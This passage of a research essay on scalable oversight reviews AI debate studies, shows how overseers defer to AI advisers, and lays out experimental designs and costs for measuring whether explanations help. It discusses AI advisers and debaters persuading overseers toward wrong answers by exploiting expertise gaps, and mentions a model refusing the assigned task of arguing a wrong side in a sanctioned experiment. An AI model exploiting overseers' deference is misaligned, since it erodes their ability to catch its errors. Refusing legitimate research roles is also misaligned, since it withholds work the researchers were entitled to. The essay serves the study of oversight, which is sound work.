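Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a target for oversight that is very close to a reference judgment. The feedback should be as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. The paper lists two advantages of hiding information from judges: their reasoning abilities stay intact, and it is clear what the AI knows that they don't. Researchers can also measure an information gap by letting some judges read the hidden text and comparing their scores with those of the other judges. A skill gap is harder to measure this way because researchers can't quickly give a judge the missing skill.

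However, according to the paper, the gap between people and future AI systems is likely to include reasoning ability and persuasiveness as well as knowledge. Michael and colleagues concede that their debates over hidden stories tested only a limited kind of expertise gap. A judge can read and understand a verified sentence from a story. Software could also confirm that a vibration trace is genuine, but the manager still wouldn't know what it meant. Khan and colleagues' results depended heavily on verified quotations, which may be much less useful to an overseer who lacks skill.

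Many researchers create a skill gap by using a weaker AI model as the judge. According to DeepMind's paper, such a judge may be too weak to follow the arguments at all, and its weaknesses may not resemble those of a person overseeing a far more capable system.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared gaps in information with gaps in skill, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

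When a text was hidden from the judges, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than they were unaided, though all of them did better still when they could read the text themselves. When no text was hidden, most of the benefit disappeared. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and both the weakest and the strongest judge did worse. The general pattern matters more than the exact scores because these models are several generations old.

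Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge had received the decisive information but failed to use it, which can't happen in the same way when that information is a plain sentence from a story.

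Elasky and colleagues found larger benefits in 2026 with newer models. Their judges saw a whole programming problem or visual puzzle and decided whether a proposed solution was correct. A program supplied the answer key. In the debates, a critic as capable as the proposer first said whether it agreed with the solution, and the two then argued before the judge. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution alone.

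| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Change in accuracy with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | +10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +0.6 |

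The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant. Macro-F1 is a score that penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", let P be the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. The score is the average over the two verdicts of

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

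In the Claude pairing, a judge that accepted every solution would have been right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been 0.378, because it would never have caught a mistake.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, for example, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. The critic also helps less when the judge is better on its own. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the gain in macro-F1 fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

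So an explanation can help across a moderate skill gap, at least when the judge is an AI model that can test a specific claim, such as "this program fails on an empty list". The weakest judges in both studies gained nothing. A manager who can't read the vibration records at all may be more like those judges than like Gemini 3 Flash.

### People who lack the expertise

Experiments with human judges are rarer. Rein's *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes an attempt to create a very large skill gap by asking people who couldn't program what a piece of code would do. Five judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs. AI models argued for one or both of the outputs, and the judges could search the web. The reference answer was the output recorded in a test case for the function, so nobody had to interpret a story or trust an expert's opinion.

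Two pilots each had ten debates and ten sessions in which a single adviser argued for an output chosen at random. Judges were right in 80% of the debates in both pilots. With a single adviser, they were right in 100% of sessions in the first pilot, which used easier questions, and 90% in the second, which used harder ones. Each percentage is based on only ten trials, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 94%.

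Rein dropped the project mainly because the AI models couldn't argue well enough for wrong outputs on easy questions, and made too many mistakes on harder ones, whichever output they defended. The high single-adviser scores resulted from this. If a lying adviser can't fool the judges, the experiment doesn't represent an AI that can exploit a gap in expertise. GPT-4 Turbo defended wrong outputs so vaguely that judges noticed, at one point appealing to a function's "metaphorical" meaning. Claude 3 Opus often refused to mislead. The gap was also smaller than planned, since one judge worked through the code step by step. DeepMind's paper counts the findings as mostly negative for debate. Rein doesn't, which seems right because the pilots showed that the setting was invalid, so they provide little evidence for or against debate.

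Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates show what a skill gap looks like. They concerned a function that resembles a standard way of writing 8 in base 3, which would give 22. The code subtracts where that method divides, and returns 222. The judges had every relevant fact on the screen. Judges also didn't know what to look up. They made little use of the search engine, and some of their searches were for a variable's name, which the programmer can choose freely.

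Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people across five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants picked the statement they believed, read what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a session with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

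The result for debate is encouraging but modest, because the group that read debates started below chance, and a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised their score to 50%. These participants also probably didn't lack skill in the sense that matters here. In one example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed has to judge statements about American policy towards them in the 1970s. That person could use the missing facts if told them, but has no way to check them, such as the verified quotations in the experiments with hidden stories.

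AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite a significant change) and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Unlike the human participants, most of these models already knew most of the answers, so their results are a poor guide to what people would do.

### When agreement reflects trust

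An overseer who can't check an explanation may follow it simply because the AI is usually right. Suppose that the AI recommends the correct decision in a share m of cases. Let s be the share of those cases in which the overseer decides correctly, and t the share in which the overseer decides correctly although the AI is wrong. The agreement score is then

$$A = ms + (1-m)t.$$

An overseer who always follows the AI has s = 1 and t = 0, and scores exactly m. If the AI is right 95% of the time, so is the overseer, without having understood anything. When there are two possible decisions, a better measure of understanding is how much more often the overseer follows the AI when it is right than when it is wrong:

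$$D = s - (1-t) = s + t - 1.$$

D is zero for someone who always follows the AI, and equally for someone who flips a coin.

An experiment on COVID-19 shows how much the agreement score can hide. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about the disease. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The researchers took their answer key from a set of claims that experts had checked against journal articles, and they screened the claims with six of the nine criteria that Irving and Askell had proposed. Participants gave an answer, questioned either two opposed GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser arguing for a randomly chosen side, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser.

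The small overall change with a single adviser conceals two large ones, which the study's detailed counts make it possible to calculate.

| The adviser argued for | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Participants moved towards the adviser by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. D was 0.23 before they heard the adviser and 0.21 afterwards, so the sessions changed many answers without making people any better at telling true claims from false ones. With an adviser who was right 90% of the time, the same responses would produce an agreement score of 79%, a gain of more than 17 points over their first answers. The decisions really would be better, but only because the adviser was reliable. (The true figure might be somewhat lower, because an AI that chooses its own answers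 makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where overseers probably do worse too.)

Prior beliefs also affected the outcome. With a single adviser, accuracy fell by about 7 points among participants with mainstream views and rose by 5 among the sceptics. After a debate, it rose by about 7 points in both groups. Averaging the two groups' scores would have hidden the fall among participants with mainstream views.

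Deference may also explain part of an earlier success. Bowman and colleagues had found that people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and their own unaided scores. In a reanalysis of the conversations, Recchia and colleagues suggest a simple strategy that could produce this result on the exam questions: answer if you know, and otherwise accept what the model tells you. If someone knows a share k of the answers and the model is equally accurate on the rest, this strategy scores

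$$A = k + (1-k)m.$$

With k = 0.4 and m = 0.75, the score is 85%. The model alone would get 75%, and the person alone would get about 55% if they guessed among four options whenever they didn't know the answer. The person catches 40% of the model's mistakes, but only on questions they could have answered without help. When the overseer can't solve any of the problems, k is zero and the score equals the model's accuracy.

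The evidence for this strategy is indirect. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none, but harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read, so they rarely knew the answer themselves.

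Recchia and colleagues' own experiments used questions on law, surgery and Lojban, with experts verifying the answers. In the main experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each question after seeing GPT-4's answer. They answered correctly 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had research tips from the model. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. One participant who couldn't resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

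A smaller experiment in the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' study shows more clearly what happened when the model was wrong. Each of 192 participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was wrong on exactly one of them. Participants were right 71% of the time overall, but only 37.5% of the time (72 of 192 cases) on the question the model had initially got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of all 192, participants had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from what the model told them, which is what good oversight would look like.

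AI judges also defer to critics. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal to their 2026 paper, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judge's behaviour is "rubber stamping", even in a pairing where debate raised its scores. Part of the drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder.

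Researchers who test explanations should therefore report s and t separately. If the AI system is good, they will need to plant errors to measure both. An AI that is right 97% of the time will make about six mistakes in 200 queries, which is too few to estimate t.

### A matched experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of skill, because they also differ in their questions, judges, AI models and ways of checking facts. Kenton and colleagues' study comes closest to a matched comparison. It used the very hard science questions of GPQA in two forms. In one form, the debaters had an expert's written explanation of the answer, but the judge didn't. The explanation also made the questions much easier for the debaters, so the two forms differed in more than the kind of gap between debaters and judge.

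A cleaner experiment would keep the managers and explanations the same and change only the file. In one version of each pump case, the experimenters withhold an inspection report that contains the decisive evidence, the sentence "the shaft has a deep crack". In the other, the manager receives the whole file, but the only evidence of the crack is a vibration trace that an engineer can interpret and the manager can't. The experimenters decide in advance whether the shaft is cracked and choose consequences so lopsided that everyone would agree on the decision. The AI's explanation is worded identically in both versions, for example: "The shaft has a deep crack and will probably fail tonight, so the pump should be closed." The explanation is wrong in half the cases.

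Each manager would judge cases of both kinds but see each pump only once, with half the managers getting each version of it. Two checks would show whether the versions match. First, without an explanation, managers should do equally badly on both. Second, with the complete file, managers should decide correctly when the evidence is the sentence, and engineers should decide correctly when it is the trace. If the engineers cannot, the trace may be ambiguous, and managers' low scores on it would not show that they lack skill.

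Researchers would then compare D across the two versions. If the decisions are independent, 200 for each combination of version and right or wrong explanation (800 in all) would give them about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. Decisions by the same manager may not be independent, so researchers might need more than 800.

Half of the managers should also be able to ask the AI for evidence and have software confirm that it is genuine. In the concealed version, a manager who asks can read the sentence about the crack, or learn that the report says the opposite. In the trace version, the same request produces a wavy line, which the manager can't interpret. If D rises with checking in the concealed version but not in the trace version, the earlier successes with hidden stories probably depended heavily on quotations and won't carry over to overseers who lack skill. If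 D is about the same in both versions, even with checking, concealed facts are a fair substitute for at least this kind of skill gap, and researchers can keep using the easier task.

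## What each reference costs and how to combine them

An experiment with 800 decisions needs a reference judgment to score each one against. Published prices for one judgment range from about 50 cents to several hundred dollars, mostly because an expert can settle some cases in two minutes while others take hours.

### Published prices

Pang and colleagues report their costs in the most detail. Each QuALITY question cost them $9.10, including discarded questions, or about $61,000 for the whole collection. Writers took about 50 minutes to write ten questions. An untimed reader then spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions and earned $14.63 on average, or 73 cents per question. This price is low because one careful reading serves 20 questions. But Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, since hearing one debate would reveal part of the plot.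 Their reference answers cost nothing extra, but each human debate probably took about two person-hours, or roughly 300 person-hours for all 154.

Expert judgments can be even cheaper than story questions when the cases are short. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, two law graduates earning $15 an hour checked whether 800 requests for advice left out necessary information. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of legal question answering, each expert received about $75 for revising or evaluating 80 items.

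Judging professional work takes far longer. In GDPval, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review an AI model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues value this time at $86, using the median wage in each occupation. They think experts as experienced as theirs cost more, but don't publish what they paid. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the cost of HealthBench's 262 physicians either. Across these examples, the time per case differs by a factor of about 50 and hourly pay by a factor of about three.

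A GDPval task takes 404 minutes and costs $361 if experts do the work themselves instead of reviewing it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) prices the same tasks this way. Its main reference is unaided experts' work, so that the reference doesn't depend on a particular AI model. It uses AI-assisted experts' work for a secondary comparison. A panel that judges explanations should work unaided for the same reason, even though it takes longer.

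Informed re-decisions don't seem to have a published price, so the figures for them below assume that an overseer's time costs $50 an hour, close to GDPval's rates.

| Reference judgment | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One request checked for *LexPilot* | 2 minutes | $0.56 |
| One item for *KoBLEX* | 2 minutes | $0.94 |
| One QuALITY question, written and checked | 20–25 minutes | $9.10 |
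| Verdict of three experts at GDPval's rates | 5.5 hours | $258 |
| Informed re-decision after an hour's study | 1 hour | $50 (assumed) |
| Informed re-decision after a day's study | 8 hours | $400 (assumed) |

None of these figures includes the researchers' own time, which may be the largest cost of a small study.

### What researchers pay once and what they pay every time

Once researchers have built a hidden-fact task, they can score any number of overseers against its answer at no further cost. They can also reuse a panel's verdict, so if 20 overseers decide the same query, a $258 verdict costs about $13 per decision. But an informed re-decision can score only the overseer who made it, so scoring 20 overseers on a single query would take 20 re-decisions and cost $8,000 at $400 each.

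Hidden-fact tasks lose much of their price advantage when they have to resemble professional work. Each GDPval task received an average of five human reviews. If those reviews took as long as the grading did, they would cost about $430 per task, not including the cost of writing the task. A convincing file on a fictional pump would probably cost closer to $430 than to $9.10.

### How many decisions a less accurate reference requires

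A cheap reference can be expensive overall, because its errors make a real gain look smaller and researchers then need more decisions to detect it. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If p₁ and p₂ are the agreement scores without and with the explanation, each group needs

$$n = (1.960+0.842)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

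decisions. The two constants give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 0.60 to 0.80, n is 79. (The formula in *Statistical primer* gives 82.) If the reference is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the overseers', the visible rise is only from 0.58 to 0.74, and n is 134.

| Accuracy of the reference | Visible rise | Decisions per group | Break-even price of an error-free reference |
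|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 to 0.80 | 79 | |
| 95% | 0.59 to 0.77 | 102 | 1.3 times as much |
| 90% | 0.58 to 0.74 | 134 | 1.7 times as much |
| 80% | 0.56 to 0.68 | 253 | 3.2 times as much |
| 70% | 0.54 to 0.62 | 594 | 7.5 times as much |

The last column divides the number of decisions by 79. It assumes that every decision needs its own reference judgment and that the overseers' time is free. If each decision costs d in overseers' time and the 90% reference costs c, an error-free reference pays for itself at any price below

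$$\frac{134}{79}(c+d)-d \approx 1.7c+0.7d.$$

With c = $10 and d = $12.50 (15 minutes of the overseer's time), that comes to about $26, or 2.6 times the price of the cheaper reference. The more the overseer's time is worth, the more it makes sense to spend on the reference.

Medical researchers face the same trade-off. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a trial with 2,512 patients that could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points with perfect outcome records. As the software reading those records becomes less accurate, the smallest detectable difference grows faster than the error rate. In *Stroke aetiological classification reliability and effect on trial sample size*, a trial that needs 392 patients when doctors classify every stroke correctly needs 663 when they misclassify 20%. This increase is smaller than the one in the table, but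 the doctors' errors concern the type of stroke, not the result of the treatment.

All these sample sizes may be too small for a real study of explanations. Researchers have to assume the size of the gain in advance, and Gan warns that even a modest overestimate can leave a study too small to detect the true gain. If the true gain is 10 points instead of 20, each group needs 354 decisions with an error-free reference and 574 with a 90% one. The formula also treats every decision as independent, but 134 decisions by the same five managers provide less information than 134 decisions by 134 different managers.

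A larger sample doesn't help when the overseer and the reference share errors. In the earlier example, an explanation made overseers less accurate but raised their agreement score from 74% to 82%. With 417 decisions per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit that doesn't exist, and with 1,000 they would have a 99% chance.

### Paying for the better reference in some cases only

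Researchers can save money by scoring every decision against a cheap reference and only a random sample against an expensive one, which then corrects the overall result as an adjudicated sample would. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how large the sample should be. Let v be the variance of the expensive score (0.16 if overseers match the panel 80% of the time), e the share of decisions that the two references score differently, and c₁ and c₂ the cheap and expensive prices. The best share of decisions to score both ways is

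$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{e}{v-e}}.$$

Suppose the cheap reference is one quick reviewer at $10 and the expensive one is a panel at $258. If they score 2% of decisions differently, researchers should send 7% of cases to the panel, which gives the same precision as using the panel for every case at 29% of the cost. If they differ on 10%, the panel has to review 25% of cases, and the study costs 83% as much as using the panel throughout. Above about 15%, adding the quick reviewer doesn't save money with this method.

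Researchers can save more by sending the panel the cases where the cheap reference is least certain, as long as they weight the results to correct for this selection. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this approach on a comparison of two chatbots, it needed about 40% of the usual budget. But both references in that test were AI models, and the researchers could take their settings from earlier comparisons, which the first study of a new kind of deference query would not have.

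*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the cheap judge is no more accurate than the AI model it judges, correcting its scores can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. The proof covers any cheap source of right-or-wrong scores, including crowdworkers, so a similar limit should apply when researchers evaluate overseers. As better explanations bring overseers closer to the accuracy of the cheap reference, using that reference saves fewer expert labels.

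Dorner and colleagues also show why researchers shouldn't skip the correction. Even if proxy scores match the true ones in 90% of cases, they can be 10 points too high for one explanation and 10 points too low for another. Without further assumptions, only a difference of more than 20 points guarantees that the better explanation gets the higher score.

### A combined design

| | Expert panel | Informed re-decision | Hidden-fact task |
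|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether the overseer decides as specialists would | Whether the overseer decides as he or she would after full study | Whether the explanation conveys known facts |
| Main bias | The experts' own priorities, and errors they share with the AI | Loyalty to the first decision, and misunderstandings that survive study | Cases that are cleaner and easier to check than real ones |
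| Cost | About $258 per query for long cases, for any number of overseers | About $50–400 per query for every overseer | From about $9 per task, perhaps over $430 for a realistic one, for any number of overseers |
| Suitable queries | Technical ones that the overseer couldn't master | Ones that depend on the overseer's values and that he or she could master in a day | Ones with decisive facts that experimenters can invent or plant |

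Suppose researchers want to compare ten styles of explanation with no explanation. They could first test all 11 groups on the same 79 hidden-fact tasks, with 79 decisions per group. If each task costs as little as a QuALITY question and each decision takes 15 minutes, this stage costs about $11,600. The AI system should be wrong in some tasks, so that researchers can see which styles make overseers follow it anyway.

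The next stage tests the two best explanation styles and the group without explanations on 134 real queries. This fresh test is necessary because the best of ten styles will have won partly by luck. Three experts decide each query without AI assistance, using a file compiled by someone other than the AI system. Their single verdict on each query is used to score all three groups, which keeps the cost of this stage to about $39,600, including $34,600 for the panel.

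The first stage saves little money. A verdict can score any number of groups, so testing all ten styles on the real queries from the start would cost about $53,000, under $2,000 more than the two stages together. The better reason for screening on hidden-fact tasks is that researchers will revise explanations after seeing the results. If they do this with the real queries, they will gradually fit the explanations to those queries and have none left for a fair final test.

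In the last stage, researchers randomly select 30 of the real queries that overseers could master in half a day. For each query, one overseer from each group studies it fully and decides it again. These 90 re-decisions cost about $18,000, bringing the total to roughly $69,000. The experts should also judge a few dozen of the hidden-fact tasks from the complete files, to show how often they miss a fact that is known to be there.

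Researchers can use the overlap to estimate how often overseers would match their own informed decisions on queries that only the panel has judged. Suppose that overseers match the panel on 74% of all the queries they could master. On the 30 queries with both references, they match the panel 70% of the time and their own re-decisions 80% of the time. Adding this 10-point difference to the 74% gives an estimate of 84%, though with so few queries it could easily be wrong by 10 points.

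*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of correction to any number of references. The method calculates how many cases to score with each reference, or combination of references, to get the most precise result for a given budget. It relies mainly on the cheap references when the budget is small and adds the expensive ones as the budget grows. It needs a first batch of cases scored with every reference to estimate how closely the references agree. Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested it on AI evaluations with automated raters, and human references may be less predictable. Hidden-fact tasks can't replace any of the scores on real queries, because the correction needs scores from different references on the same cases.

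### When the references conflict

If a panel disagrees with the answer to a hidden-fact task, the experimenters should check whether the complete file supports their answer. If it does, their answer stands and the panel has made an error. If it doesn't, they should drop the task for every group.

When the panel and the overseer disagree on a real query, the right response depends on why, so researchers should ask both to estimate the chance of each outcome. If the engineers and the manager both put the chance of a pump failure at 0.3, and the manager still decides to wait, they differ about how bad a failure would be, and the manager's decision is the reference. If the manager instead puts the chance at 0.1, they disagree about a fact, and a specialist who hasn't seen either verdict should examine the original records. Researchers then show the manager the specialist's finding and ask for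 a final decision. If the manager can't follow the finding, researchers can calculate the decision from the specialist's probability and the losses the manager assigns to the outcomes. If the specialist can't resolve the disagreement either, and the decision depends on it, the query has no settled answer.

Researchers should write this rule down before they see how overseers decided with the explanations, or they will be tempted to choose whichever reference makes the explanations look better. The specialist should also examine a random sample of queries on which the panel and the manager agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

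An explanation as a whole can also do well at one stage and poorly at another. If it raises overseers' agreement with the panel but doesn't help on hidden-fact tasks, the experts may share its errors, and researchers should check more of the panel's verdicts before trusting the gain. If it helps on hidden-fact tasks but not on real queries, overseers may lack the skill to use the information in it. If it brings overseers closer to the panel but further from their own informed decisions, it may be persuading them to adopt the engineers' priorities. In that case, researchers shouldn't average the two results, because the gain on one would hide the loss on the other.
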